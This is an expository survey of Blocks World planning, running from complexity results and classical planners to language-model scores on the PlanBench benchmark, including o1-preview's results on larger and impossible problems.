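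### Putting everything on the table first

Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, point out that two passes are enough to build any required towers. The first pass moves the blocks to the table one at a time, starting from the top of each tower. The second builds the required towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so ten blocks need at most 20 moves, or 40 actions in the version with four kinds of action.

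This works for every solvable problem. It is also easy to check whether a problem is solvable. The goal must mention only blocks that exist and must not be contradictory, for instance by requiring two blocks to sit directly on the same one.

A slightly better version leaves blocks where they are if they are already in place. A block is in place if the stack from it down to the table is compatible with the goal. A block that sits on the right block may still have to move, because the one underneath may have to. Blocks that are in place never have to move, and every other block has to move at least once.

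Suppose q of the m blocks are in place at the start. Every valid plan then has at least m − q moves. The table-first method needs at most two moves for each block that is out of place, or 2(m − q) in total, so its plans are never more than twice as long as the optimal plan.

Table-first plans can come close to that limit. Suppose A is on B, B on C, and C on D, with E alone on the table, and the goal is the same tower upside down on top of E. An optimal plan has four moves: A onto E, B onto A, C onto B, and D onto C. The table-first method uses three moves to put A, B and C on the table and four to build the new tower. For a tower of t blocks, it uses 2t − 1 moves, while an optimal plan uses t.

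### An algorithm that saves moves

In their 1992 paper, Gupta and Nau give an algorithm that avoids most of this waste by moving a block straight to its final place whenever possible. They describe it as hill-climbing, meaning that it always takes a step that makes immediate progress if there is one. Slightly condensed, it works like this:

1. If the goal is contradictory or mentions a block that doesn't exist, report failure.
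2. If the current state satisfies the goal, stop.
3. If a clear block is out of place and the goal puts it on a block that is itself clear and in place, move it there. Return to step 2.
4. If a clear block is out of place and the goal doesn't put it on any other block, move it to the table. Return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, choose any clear block that is out of place and move it to the table. Return to step 2.

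The running time grows no faster than the cube of the problem's size. The plan is at most twice the optimal length, since no block moves more than twice and blocks already in place don't move.

Gupta and Nau also prove that steps 3 and 4 never make a plan longer than it has to be. Only step 5 can do that, because the block it puts on the table will have to move again, and some choices of block are better than others. If the algorithm could always make the best choice there, its plan would be optimal, with a length of exactly

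m − q + r

moves. Here m is again the number of blocks and q the number in place at the start, while r is the smallest number of times that step 5 has to be used. Each block that is out of place makes one move to its final place, and each use of step 5 adds one extra move.

For the Sussman anomaly, m is 3 and both q and r are 0, which gives the familiar three moves. C starts out of place, so step 3 cannot put B on it yet. Step 4 moves C to the table, and step 3 then puts B on C and A on B. The algorithm avoids the anomaly because it never builds on a block that still has to move.

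### What a deadlock is

Step 5 is needed when blocks obstruct each other. In the simplest case with two towers, A is on C, D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C.

```
Start        Goal

 A   D        D   A
 C   E        C   E
```

Only A and D are out of place, but A cannot go onto E while D is on it, and D cannot go onto C while A is on it. One of them has to be moved to the table first. For example, the plan can move A to the table, D onto C, and then A onto E. The formula gives the same length, 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 moves.

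Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. A set of blocks is deadlocked if none of them is in place and they can be ordered in a cycle so that each block must end up above something that the next block is now above. Here A must end up above E, which is now under D, and D must end up above C, which is now under A.

A single block can also force an extra move. Suppose A is on B, C is alone on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A is already on the right block, but B has to move onto C, so A has to move to the table first and back onto B afterwards. Again, two blocks are out of place, and the shortest plan has three moves.

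The Sussman anomaly contains no deadlock. A deadlocked block has to be above another block at the start and above another block in the goal. A and B start on the table, and C ends on the table, so none of the three can be deadlocked.

A planner that takes one goal at a time can solve the two-tower deadlock optimally. If it starts with on(A,E), it moves D to the table and A onto E, then moves D onto C without disturbing A. Starting with on(D,C) works equally well. Deadlocks are thus distinct from the conflicts between goals for which textbooks had made the Blocks World famous. Gupta and Nau's algorithm handles these conflicts easily and finds an optimal plan for every problem that has no deadlocks.

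### Why it is hard to choose which blocks to set aside

When a single deadlock involves two blocks, setting either one aside adds one extra move. The choice matters when deadlocks overlap, because setting one block aside may break several at once. Gupta and Nau use a 13-block problem to show that the obvious strategy of picking the block that breaks the most deadlocks can fail.

```
Start                Goal

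             J                    J
 A   D   G   K        A   D   G   C
 B   E   H   L        K   L   M   F
 C   F   I   M        B   E   H   I
```

J is deadlocked separately with A, D and G. Each of those three also blocks itself, since A has to end up above B again, D above E and G above H. Moving J to the table breaks three deadlocks, while moving A, D or G breaks only two. But A, D and G have to go to the table anyway, and once they have, J doesn't have to. Plans that put J on the table take at least 16 moves, and the best plan without that move takes 15. Only I starts in place, so the formula gives 13 − 1 + 3 = 15.

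Gupta and Nau use the feedback arc set problem to prove that no fast method can always make the right choice, assuming P ≠ NP. Given a set of points connected by arrows, the task is to delete as few arrows as possible so that following the remaining ones never leads back to the starting point. Earlier work had shown that this problem is NP-complete.

Gupta and Nau translate any such diagram into blocks. Each point becomes a tower with "outgoing" blocks in its upper half and "incoming" blocks in its lower half. For an arrow from point 1 to point 2, an outgoing block from tower 1 must end up on an incoming block from tower 2. All the other blocks must end up on the table.

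An incoming block from tower 2 is not in place until it has left the tower, and it cannot leave until the whole upper half has been removed. If another arrow leads back from point 2 to point 1, an outgoing block in that upper half is held up by tower 1 in the same way, so the two outgoing blocks are deadlocked, just like A and D. Longer loops of arrows produce deadlocks of more blocks. Setting an outgoing block aside on the table breaks every deadlock it belongs to, just as deleting its arrow breaks every loop through that arrow.

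The minimum number of blocks a planner has to set aside therefore equals the minimum number of arrows whose deletion removes all the loops. For p points, the blocks problem has p towers of 2p + 3 blocks each, and every block except the bottom one in each tower is out of place. This problem has a plan of at most 2p² + 2p + k moves exactly when deleting k or fewer arrows can remove all the loops. For example, two points with an arrow in each direction give 14 blocks, 12 of them out of place. One arrow must be deleted, so the shortest plan has 13 moves.

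A program that always found optimal Blocks World plans in polynomial time could therefore also solve the feedback arc set problem, and so every problem in NP, in polynomial time. Optimal planning in the Blocks World is thus NP-hard. Helmert (2001), in *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation and Manipulation Domains*, notes that the proof also covers the version with separate actions for lifting a block and setting it down, if the limit on the plan's length is doubled.

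However, the problem is no worse than NP-hard. Someone with a fast way to answer whether a problem has a plan of at most L moves could try different values of L to find the optimal length, then test first moves until one left a problem solvable in L − 1 moves. Repeating this for each later move would produce the whole plan after a polynomial number of questions.

The result also settled a disagreement. Before publishing, Gupta and Nau had asked several prominent planning researchers how hard it was to find shortest plans when the goal specifies the position of every block. Some thought it was obviously easy and others obviously hard. The proof uses goals of this kind, so it shows that the problem is hard.

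Erol and colleagues trace the difficulty to moves that take a block directly from one tower to another. In Bylander's version, which forbids such moves, the length of the shortest plan is easy to calculate. A block that is in place needs no move, a block that starts or ends on the table needs one, and any other block needs two. The deadlock with A and D then takes four moves instead of three. When Erol and colleagues allow direct moves, deciding whether a plan of a given length exists becomes NP-complete, because it is hard to find out which blocks can skip the table.

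### Smaller tables and blocks of different sizes

The table-first method requires a table with room for every block. Gupta and Nau also examine tables that can hold only a limited number of towers. If the limit is at least three and both the start and the goal fit on the table, finding a valid plan is still easy. Reaching the next block needed may require moving other blocks back and forth between two temporary towers, so some blocks may move many times. Finding an optimal plan remains NP-hard.

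Varying the block sizes alone changes none of the main results, even if no block may rest on a smaller one. Combining different sizes with a limited table changes them greatly, because the resulting problems include the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player must move disks of different sizes from one of three locations to another, one at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. Gupta and Nau represent the locations as three large blocks that fill the table, and the disks as smaller blocks on top of them.

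The shortest solution for p disks has 2ᵖ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and more than a million for twenty. No planner can write out such a plan in polynomial time. Settling for a plan that isn't optimal no longer helps, because every valid plan is at least as long. Helmert finds the same kind of growth in a more general family of construction problems with limited table space.

### What the theorems mean for a test

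Helmert argues that comparisons of planners should take results like these into account. If finding an optimal plan is no harder than finding any plan, there is no reason to accept long plans. In the standard Blocks World, finding an optimal plan is much harder, so a planner that quickly returns a somewhat longer plan is not simply worse than a slow one that returns the shortest.

A test that accepts any valid plan therefore measures something different from a test that requires the shortest plan. If any valid plan counts, a solver can get full marks with the table-first method. It has to read the towers correctly, track which blocks are clear and build in the right order, but it never has to weigh one choice against another. Adding blocks makes the plan longer and gives the solver more chances to make mistakes, but it doesn't make the choices harder.

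A solver's optimality score also depends on whether it recognizes which blocks can move directly to their final positions without being put on the table first. The difficulty of recognizing them depends on the deadlocks as well as the number of blocks. The hill-climbing algorithm always finds an optimal plan for problems without deadlocks, so even a perfect score on many such problems would not show that a solver can choose well between overlapping deadlocks. A test of that ability has to include problems like the one with 13 blocks.

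The theorems also imply little about the difficulty of any particular small problem. With five blocks, a program can search all 866 states and find a shortest plan almost immediately. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows in the worst case as blocks are added, and a test with a small, fixed number of blocks may never show that growth.

Optimality is also harder to score, because a plan validator doesn't check whether a shorter plan exists. The test's designers need to know the optimal length, and computing it is itself NP-hard. This is often manageable in practice, since Slaney and Thiébaux report that their program for optimal plans performs well on problems with up to about 150 blocks.

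## Experiments with classical planners on blocks problems

The theorems about the Blocks World describe only the worst case. In 1994, John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux of the Australian National University began to investigate how long a typical plan is and how hard a typical problem is, using programs written only for blocks problems. General planners, which have to work in any domain, did much worse on blocks problems, largely because of how they estimate the distance to the goal.

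### Generating random problems

An obvious way to generate a random arrangement is to pick a block at random, put it either on the table or on any clear block already placed, with equal probability, and continue until no blocks are left. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World Revisited*, point out that this method is biased, because the table should not be as likely as each of the other places. The bias is already large with three blocks:

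| Type of arrangement | Share of the 13 arrangements | Share from the obvious method |
|---|---|---|
| One tower of three | 46% | 25% |
| A tower of two and a single block | 46% | 58% |
| All three on the table | 8% | 17% |

An experiment with such problems would include too many short towers, and a planner's average score would partly reflect the generator.

Slaney and Thiébaux's own generator, BWSTATES, makes every arrangement equally likely. It starts with each block as a separate tower floating in the air. At each step it takes a floating tower and puts it either on the table or on top of another tower, which may itself still be floating. To get the probabilities right, it needs to know how many arrangements each choice leaves open. Write g(f, t) for the number of arrangements that are still possible with f floating towers and t towers on the table. When nothing is floating, only one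 arrangement is left, so g(0, t) = 1. Otherwise

g(f + 1, t) = g(f, t + 1) + (f + t) × g(f, t)

The first term counts the arrangements that put the next tower on the table, and the second counts those that put it on one of the f + t other towers. For three blocks, g(3, 0) = g(2, 1) + 2 × g(2, 0) = 7 + 2 × 3 = 13. The program therefore puts the first block on the table with probability 7/13 and on each of the other two with probability 3/13.

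### The length of typical plans

Slaney and Thiébaux compared three fast methods: the table-first method, Gupta and Nau's hill-climbing algorithm, and a variant of hill-climbing. When the variant gets stuck, it looks for a deadlock and sets aside a block from it, instead of any clear block that is out of place.

Slaney and Thiebaux (1996), in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, show that all three can run in time proportional to the number of blocks. Gupta and Nau had shown only that the running time of theirs grows no faster than the cube of that number. To achieve this, the program works out once which blocks are in place, then keeps one list of blocks that are ready to move to their final positions and another of blocks that are stuck. Each move changes the status of at most four blocks, so the time needed to update the lists doesn't depend on the total number of blocks.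 On mid-1990s computers, these programs handled ten thousand blocks in about a second.

This speed let researchers measure averages on large problems. In a random problem with 100 blocks, about ten blocks start on the table, about ten end there, and nearly all are out of place. The table-first method moves those twenty blocks once and the other eighty twice, for a total of about 180 moves. In Slaney and Thiébaux's experiments, table-first plans were about 1.22 times as long as optimal ones, well below the worst-case factor of two. At that ratio, the optimal plan for 100 blocks takes nearly 150 moves.

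Most of the extra moves in an optimal plan are also easy to identify. About 40% of the blocks are deadlocked on their own, because they have to end up above some block that they are already above. Each of them has to move twice in any plan. With 100 blocks, that makes about 140 moves before counting any deadlocks between different blocks. Only about ten more moves could depend on the difficult choices behind the NP-hardness proof.

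Slaney and Thiébaux conjectured that, as the number of blocks grows without limit, the simplest method might do as well on average as an optimal one. This would require almost every block in a very large random problem to move twice.

### Finding optimal plans and hard problems

Their optimal solver keeps a list of known deadlocks and finds the smallest set of blocks that contains at least one block from each. It then runs the hill-climbing algorithm, allowing only the blocks in this set to be set aside. If the algorithm reaches the goal, the plan is optimal, since a smaller set would not break all the known deadlocks. If the algorithm gets stuck, some deadlock is missing from the list, so the solver finds one, adds it and tries again.

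Suppose a problem has three deadlocks: B on its own, C with D, and D with E. The solver starts with the single-block deadlocks, so it sets aside B and gets stuck. It may then discover the deadlock between D and E and try setting aside B and E, but C and D still block each other. Once all three deadlocks are on the list, the smallest set containing a block from each is B and D, and the solver reaches the goal.

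The time this takes depends on the number of towers as well as the number of blocks. Slaney and Thiébaux found that the hardest problems with 100 blocks have around 14 towers. With many more towers, most are short and there are few deadlocks. With very few, the towers are tall, but the deadlocks involve few blocks and leave little choice about which one to set aside. The hard region extends from about 10 to 20 towers, so uniformly random problems, which have about 10, lie at its edge. Because good methods for blocks problems are all fast, Slaney and Thiébaux recommend comparing planners by the length of their plans instead of their speed.

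### Planning without delete lists

A program written for blocks problems can use facts that a person has worked out in advance. For example, it can avoid moving any block that is already in place and put any block it sets aside on the table. A general planner receives only the PDDL files and must solve the problem with a method that also works for trucks and lifts. Bonet and Geffner (2001), who developed the general planner HSP, acknowledged a "performance gap" between planners like theirs and specialized solvers.

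HSP and many of its successors search forward from the initial state and use a heuristic, an estimate of how many actions remain, to decide which state to explore next. Around 2000, the most successful way to compute this estimate was to ignore the actions' delete lists, which simplifies the problem. Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analyses an ideal version of this heuristic, the length of the shortest plan for the simplified problem. Computing that length is NP-hard, so practical planners use a reasonably short plan instead, which they can find in polynomial time.

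The Sussman anomaly shows how the heuristic can fail. C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is A on B on C. Without delete lists, five actions are enough:

1. unstack(C,A) makes A clear, and the hand still counts as empty.
2. pick-up(A) is therefore legal, even though the hand already holds C.
3. stack(A,B) achieves the first goal, and B still counts as clear.
4. pick-up(B) is legal even though A is on top of B.
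5. stack(B,C) achieves the second goal.

The estimate is therefore 5, close to the true distance of 6. Only two actions are legal in the initial state. Lifting C off A is correct, and picking up B is the mistake that leads into the trap, but the state after picking up B has the lower estimate.

| State | Estimated actions remaining | True number |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 5 | 6 |
| After unstack(C,A) | 5 | 5 |
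| After pick-up(B) | 4 | 7 |
| After pick-up(B) and stack(B,C) | 4 | 8 |

With B in the hand, the simplified problem needs only stack(B,C), unstack(C,A), pick-up(A) and stack(A,B). The heuristic ignores the fact that putting B on C would prevent C from being unstacked from A. The STRIPS program went wrong for the same reason thirty years earlier.

A planner that always follows the lower estimate picks up B and then finds no better state nearby. To reach the closest state with an estimate below 4, the planner has to take four actions: put B back, lift C, put C down and pick up another block.

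### How a general planner copes

The planner FF (Fast Forward) has a search method designed for such situations, which Hoffmann and Nebel (2001) call enforced hill-climbing in *The FF Planning System*. When no neighbouring state has a lower estimate, FF examines all states two actions away, then three, and so on, until it finds one that does. This works well if a better state is always close, but the number of states to examine can grow exponentially with the distance to that state.

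FF also has two methods for handling goals that must be achieved in a certain order, and Hoffmann and Nebel use blocks to explain the problem. Suppose A, B and C are all on the table, the goals are A on B and B on C, and the planner stacks A on B first. The simplified plan for the remaining goal then begins with unstack(A,B), which would undo the goal just achieved. FF therefore treats that goal as achieved too early and discards the state. It would discard the last state in the table above by the same test. The other method compares the goals in pairs before the search begins and tries to order them sensibly, such as B on C before A on B.

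Neither device removes the underlying difficulty. Hoffmann studied 30 standard test domains and asked how far a planner might have to go from a misleading state before the estimate could improve. For 12 of them, he proved that this distance has a fixed limit regardless of problem size. He also proved that the Blocks World with four actions has no such limit.

In his example, the planner has to move a tower onto another block and keep its order. For a ten-block tower, the initial estimate is 11 actions, because all but one of the goals are already true and the heuristic ignores the fact that taking the tower apart makes them false. The whole plan takes 38 actions. During the first half, the estimate rises to 20, increasing with each block the planner puts on the table, even though these moves are correct.

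Hoffmann lists this version of the Blocks World among the most challenging domains for FF. The version without a hand, in which one action moves a block, has no states of this kind under the ideal heuristic, and FF is much more efficient there. Part of the difference may be that its plans are half as long. Even so, a planner's results on the same blocks puzzle can depend heavily on how the actions are written.

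### The 2000 planning competition

The Blocks World was one of five domains in the second International Planning Competition, held in 2000. Bacchus (2000), who organized the competition, describes its two tracks in *The Role of Logic in Planning*. Planners in the automatic track received only the description of the domain and the problem, while developers in the other track could add hand-written knowledge about the domain. Bacchus calls the results of the two tracks incomparable and assessed them separately.

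The WITAS Project's *TALPlanner Wins First Prize at AIPS Planning Competition* gives the clearest account of the blocks results. It comes from the group that built TALplanner, one of the winners, but Bacchus likewise describes TALplanner as by far the fastest planner in the competition.

| Track | Planner | Blocks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | System R | 50 | 1,000 seconds |
| With hand-written knowledge | TALplanner | 500 | little more than a second |
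| With hand-written knowledge | System R | 500 | about a minute and a half |

System R was the only automatic planner that consistently scaled to relatively large blocks problems, although FF won the track overall. Each planner had 30 minutes of computing time per problem, according to ICAPS, the planning conference that keeps the competition's records. Most ran on a 500 MHz Pentium III.

In *System R*, Lin describes a descendant of the STRIPS program that works on one unsatisfied goal at a time and returns to any goal it has undone along the way. This approach was notorious for producing long plans because of the Sussman anomaly, and System R shortened them by removing consecutive actions that cancelled each other out. Lin reports that the approach works extremely well on blocks but not at all on FreeCell, a card game that was also in the competition.

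In the track with hand-written knowledge, System R's rules for blocks were short. To clear a block, System R first had to clear the block on top of it. To empty the hand, it had to put down whatever the hand was holding. A further step sorted the goals so that each tower grew from the bottom up. With these rules, System R needed almost no search. TALplanner instead expressed its knowledge as logical conditions that every sequence of states had to satisfy. A condition might forbid moving a block that is already in place. TALplanner abandoned any partial plan that violated a condition.

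The 500-block results therefore measure how efficiently a program applies a solution that people have already found. They are more comparable to the results of Slaney and Thiébaux's specialized programs than to those of the automatic planners, which were not given a solution. The WITAS Project reports a comment at the conference that the Blocks World was no longer interesting, even as a benchmark.

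### The dispute over toy problems

Critics had long dismissed the Blocks World as a toy. The competition moved towards practical problems, and for 2004 the organizers put considerable effort into adapting tasks such as directing airport ground traffic and transporting oil products through pipelines.

Rintanen (2004) makes a more specific criticism in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*. Almost every standard test domain can be solved by a simple polynomial-time algorithm written for it, such as the table-first method for blocks. Organizers made the problems harder by adding objects, until some had at least 2,000 atoms and 40,000 actions. Rintanen considers such problems large but easy, and therefore a poor basis for conclusions about planners in general.

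To show what small but difficult problems look like, he generated random problems with only 20 atoms and between 36 and 120 actions. Each action had three preconditions and two effects, and the goal reversed the truth value of every atom. The problems were hardest with about 40 actions. The description of such a problem is about as long as that of a Blocks World problem with four blocks, which has 25 atoms and 32 actions. But four blocks have only 125 reachable states, whereas 20 atoms allow more than a million.

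Rintanen used a program that explored all reachable states to find out which problems had a plan, and it took at most about two minutes per problem. FF and LPG, two leading planners of the time, each failed to solve some of the solvable problems within ten minutes. A planner that translated each problem into a logical formula and passed it to a general-purpose solver did better than both.

FF performed poorly partly because, to save time, it considers only actions that look useful in the simplified plan without delete lists. Rintanen found that this shortcut helped on many of the large, easy test problems but was a serious handicap on his small, hard ones. This supports his criticism that a technique can improve a planner's scores on the standard domains and make it worse elsewhere.

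Slaney and Thiébaux had already defended toy domains on different grounds. In the abstract of *Blocks World Revisited* (2001), they welcomed the trend towards real applications but objected to the "fashionable disparagement" of toys. They attributed much of the toys' bad reputation to researchers who understood them only superficially, and so ran poor experiments and learned little from them. In an earlier report, they joked that friends were beginning to worry about them, and asked why they weren't "obsessed with truck schedules like everybody else". They answered that complaining about the difficulty of planning is not enough, and that researchers need to find out which features make a problem hard and which make it manageable.

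This defence doesn't refute Rintanen, since a well-understood domain can still be unrepresentative, but it does show what a careful experiment with blocks can establish. For example, if a planner's plans for 100 random blocks average 180 moves, Slaney and Thiébaux's measurements show that it has done no better than putting every misplaced block on the table first. A researcher who knows only the worst-case theorem might be impressed that the plans are well below twice the optimal length.

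## Language models on the PlanBench test set

Programs written for the Blocks World had largely solved it by 2000, but researchers returned to it when people began to ask whether language models can plan. In 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University released PlanBench to test this. Earlier claims that language models could plan rested mostly on everyday tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that planning is hard to distinguish from recall of world knowledge in such tasks. Human judges also tend to accept a plausible plan without checking that anyone could carry it out. In the Blocks World, by contrast, a plan validator can determine whether a plan is valid.

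### From PDDL to English and back

A PlanBench test runs in five steps:

1. A generator from the planning competitions creates a random problem in PDDL.
2. A translator turns the problem into English, using a fixed phrase for each kind of atom and action.
3. The language model reads the rules, usually a solved example, and the problem. It then writes a plan with one action per line.
4. Another program turns each line back into a formal action. In "stack the orange block on top of the red block", the verb gives the action and the nouns give the blocks.
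5. VAL checks the plan.

Only the domain file, the generator and the phrases are specific to blocks, so researchers can add other domains. PlanBench includes Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages, and versions of both domains with changed names. It has about 26,250 prompts in total.

Most published scores come from one fixed set of 600 Blocks World problems. Each problem has 3 to 5 blocks and an optimal plan of 2 to 16 actions. Achieving one goal in a problem may make another easier, make it harder or have no effect on it.

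Shortened and slightly reworded, a prompt looks like this:

```
RULES    I can pick up, unstack, put down or stack a block.
         I can lift one block at a time, if nothing is on it.
         (and about ten more sentences)

EXAMPLE  The blue block is on the orange block.
         The red and yellow blocks are on the table.
         Goal: the orange block is on the blue block.
         Plan: unstack blue from orange
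               put blue on the table
               pick up orange
               stack orange on blue

PROBLEM  The red block is on the blue block.
         The yellow block is on the orange block.
         Goal: the orange block is on the red block.
         Plan:
```

The shortest solution uses the same four kinds of action as the example, in the same order. Only the colours differ, so a model could solve this problem by copying the pattern. GPT-4 instead wrote the valid six-action plan described earlier, which moves the red block unnecessarily.

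### The eight kinds of task

Writing a valid plan is one of PlanBench's eight tasks. The table gives the 2023 results for GPT-4 and InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Write any valid plan | 34% | 7% |
| Cost-optimal planning | Write a valid plan with the lowest total cost | 33% | 6% |
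| Plan verification | Decide whether a plan is valid and, if not, say what is wrong | 59% | 12% |
| Reasoning about plan execution | Give the state that results from a series of legal actions | 32% | 1% |
| Replanning | Write a new plan after an unexpected change | 48% | 7% |
| Plan generalization | Extend a pattern shown in an example plan | 28% | 10% |
| Plan reuse | Solve a problem that needs only the first part of an example plan | 65% | 17% |
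| Goal reformulation | Solve the example problem again with its goal stated differently | 58–87% | 61–78% |

In the replanning task, the unexpected change always happens while the hand is holding a block. The block moves from the hand onto a clear block, and the model has to continue from there. The generalization task uses 500 separate problems, which a solver can complete by adding one clear block after another to a stack.

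The high scores for goal reformulation are weak evidence of planning ability, because the prompt already contains a plan that works. InstructGPT-3 could hardly plan, yet it scored 78% when only the order of the goals changed, slightly more than GPT-4 did.

In the execution task, the solver only applies the add and delete lists, as in the state table for the three-block problem, and makes no choices. GPT-4 still gave the right final state only about a third of the time. Since it had difficulty keeping track of what the actions did, its trouble with planning probably didn't come only from choosing the wrong ones.

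GPT-4 solved 198 problems when required to find an optimal plan and 206 when any valid plan was enough. The problems have so few blocks that the obvious valid plan is often also the shortest, even though optimal planning is NP-hard and finding any plan is easy.

### How well people do

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave 50 people one randomly chosen problem each. Thirty-nine people (78%) found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although the instructions did not require this.

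According to an early version of the paper, participants read the same rules as the models and worked through an example. They then wrote a plan in their own words and translated it by choosing actions from a list. Valmeekam and colleagues paid a bonus for a valid plan and checked the free-form plans by hand in case someone had made a mistake in translating.

The 78% success rate comes from only 50 people, so sampling error alone allows a true rate of about 65% to 87%. In a separate group of 23 people, 17 (74%) succeeded. Each person attempted only one problem, so the figure shows how many people succeeded on a first attempt, not how many of the 600 problems a practised person could solve. Anyone who understands the rules can solve all 600 by putting the blocks on the table first, so most of the failures were probably due to carelessness or misunderstanding.

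The researchers also tested whether a language model's suggestions help people. They showed 48 people a plan by GPT-4, and 49 others worked without one. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or mental effort, and three people in the assisted group accepted a wrong suggestion.

### Scores from GPT-3 to o1-preview

The Arizona State group tested new models on the same 600 problems for years. The table shows how many problems each model solved when given English prompts, with and without a solved example.

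| Model | First reported | Solved with an example | Solved without an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | by early 2023 | 6 | – |
| InstructGPT-3 | by early 2023 | 41 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 37 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 206 | 210 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 101 | 143 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 2024 | 76 | 205 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 170 | 213 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 138 | 241 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 346 | 329 |
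| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 289 | 356 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 2024 | 284 | 376 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | – | 340 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | – | 587 |

GPT-3 and InstructGPT-3 solved none of the five-block problems, and none of their valid plans had more than eight actions. GPT-4 did much better but solved only about a third of the set, far below the human rate of 78%. By September 2024, the best ordinary language model was Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, which solved 62.6%.

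That month, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it within a week in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), and it solved 97.8% of the problems. The smaller o1-mini, also a reasoning model, solved fewer than LLaMA 3.1 405B, so training a model to reason before answering did not guarantee a high score.

Earlier models had to produce the right format themselves, but o1-preview did not always follow the formatting instructions. The researchers therefore had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, convert its answers into PDDL. This may have been more forgiving, but changing a plan's format does not make an invalid plan valid, so the conversion is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 percentage points.

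### How much the prompt matters

The wording of a problem made a large difference to the language models of 2023 and 2024, though it makes none to a classical planner. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the problems both in natural language and directly in PDDL. Without an example, GPT-4 solved 210 problems in natural language and 106 in PDDL. With an example, it solved 206 in natural language and 75 in PDDL.

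The group reported the higher English scores, which it considered fairer to the models. But English is less precise than PDDL. A model might take "on top of" to include blocks further up the tower, whereas in PDDL the actions alone determine what on(A,B) means.

Eight of the ten ordinary models in the 2024 comparison did better without a solved example, and LLaMA 3 70B solved almost three times as many problems without one. Removing the example also moves LLaMA 3.1 405B ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet into first place, and GPT-4 goes from solving 68 more problems than GPT-4 Turbo to solving 31 fewer.

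GPT-4's PlanBench score ranged from 12.5% to 35.6% on the same problems, depending on the prompt's language, its example and whether it included an instruction to write out the reasoning. A PlanBench percentage from this period therefore describes a model together with a prompt. A difference of ten points between two models means little if the researchers used different prompts.

### Larger problems and impossible ones

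The 2024 study also gave o1-preview 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and optimal plans of 20 to 40 actions. It solved 26 of them (23.63%), mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 actions.

One of the six-block problems shows how it could fail:

```
Start    Goal

 D        D
 B        B
 F        C
 E        A
 C        F
 A        E
```

The first four actions of o1-preview's plan are unstack(D,B), put-down(D), unstack(B,F) and stack(B,C). The fourth is illegal because E is still on C, so VAL would reject the plan at that step, even though the remaining actions take the tower apart and rebuild it in the right order.

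The table-first method solves this problem in 20 actions, and no shorter plan exists. A solver faces no difficult choices and only has to keep track of a longer series of changes.

The drop from 97.8% to 23.63% was not due to size alone. The small problems were in English and the large ones in PDDL, and switching from English to PDDL had cut GPT-4's score by roughly half or more. Valmeekam and colleagues also noticed that the amount of reasoning o1-preview produced levelled off on longer problems, and suspected a limit in the early version of the model, which may have lowered its performance. The model was unreliable on these longer problems in PDDL, but the result does not show how much of the decline was due to the number of blocks.

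The researchers then made 100 of the standard problems impossible by adding one more requirement to the goal. For example, one goal required C to be directly on D and D to be directly on C. In the Blocks World, every goal that isn't contradictory has a plan, so a solver can recognize an impossible problem from its goal without searching for a plan.

On these problems, o1-preview's answers fell into three groups:

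| Answer | Share of the impossible problems |
|---|---|
| Stated that no plan exists | 27% |
| Gave an empty plan without an explanation | 19% |
| Gave a full plan, which could not be valid | 54% |

Earlier models had almost never identified an impossible problem, whereas o1-preview identified 27% of them. It never called any of the 600 solvable problems impossible. Some of its wrong answers included strange justifications. One counted A as being on C because A was on B and B was on C. Another counted a goal as achieved because it had been true at some point during the plan. The problems were in PDDL, where neither reading is possible.

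### Cost and time

Fast Downward solved all 600 standard problems, taking 0.265 seconds for each on average.

| System | Standard problems solved | Average time per problem | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 600 | 0.265 seconds | essentially nothing |
| o1-mini | 340 | 10.84 seconds | $3.69 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 40.43 seconds | $42.12 |

At these speeds, Fast Downward takes less than three minutes to work through the whole set one problem at a time, and o1-preview takes nearly seven hours. GPT-4 cost $1.80 per 100 problems. OpenAI charged for o1-preview's hidden reasoning, whose length users could not control, and the group spent almost $1,900 on its o1 experiments in less than a week.

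The planner has an advantage in this comparison because it receives the problem in PDDL and cannot read the English version. The researchers reply that an ordinary language model can translate the problem cheaply and leave the planning to a classical planner. This is a good argument against using o1-preview to solve Blocks World problems, but it matters less if the test is meant to show what the model can do by itself.

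In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, a later journal version of the study, Valmeekam et al. call accuracy alone "misleading and incomplete". Their case study indicates that other ways of using more computation on each answer can do just as well for the same price.

### Retrieval or reasoning

The researchers interpreted the early results as "approximate retrieval", meaning that the models produced text resembling what they had read instead of working out a plan. They based this interpretation partly on a test in which they took the problems InstructGPT-3 had solved and replaced the example in each prompt. Accuracy fell sharply, although the rules and the problems were unchanged.

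This suggests that the model depended on similarities between the example and the problem, but the test included only problems that InstructGPT-3 had already solved, which made up just 7% of the set. If some of those successes were lucky, almost any change to the prompt would have lowered the score. A fairer test would also have counted the problems that the model solved only with the second example.

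To analyze GPT-4's failures, Valmeekam and colleagues checked its plans under easier rules that ignored the actions' preconditions, their delete lists or both. When both are ignored, every action is legal and no atom ever becomes false, so a plan works as long as each goal was true at the start or is on the add list of some action in the plan. About 39% of GPT-4's plans failed even this test. These plans lacked at least one action that the goal required, so reordering their actions would not have fixed them.

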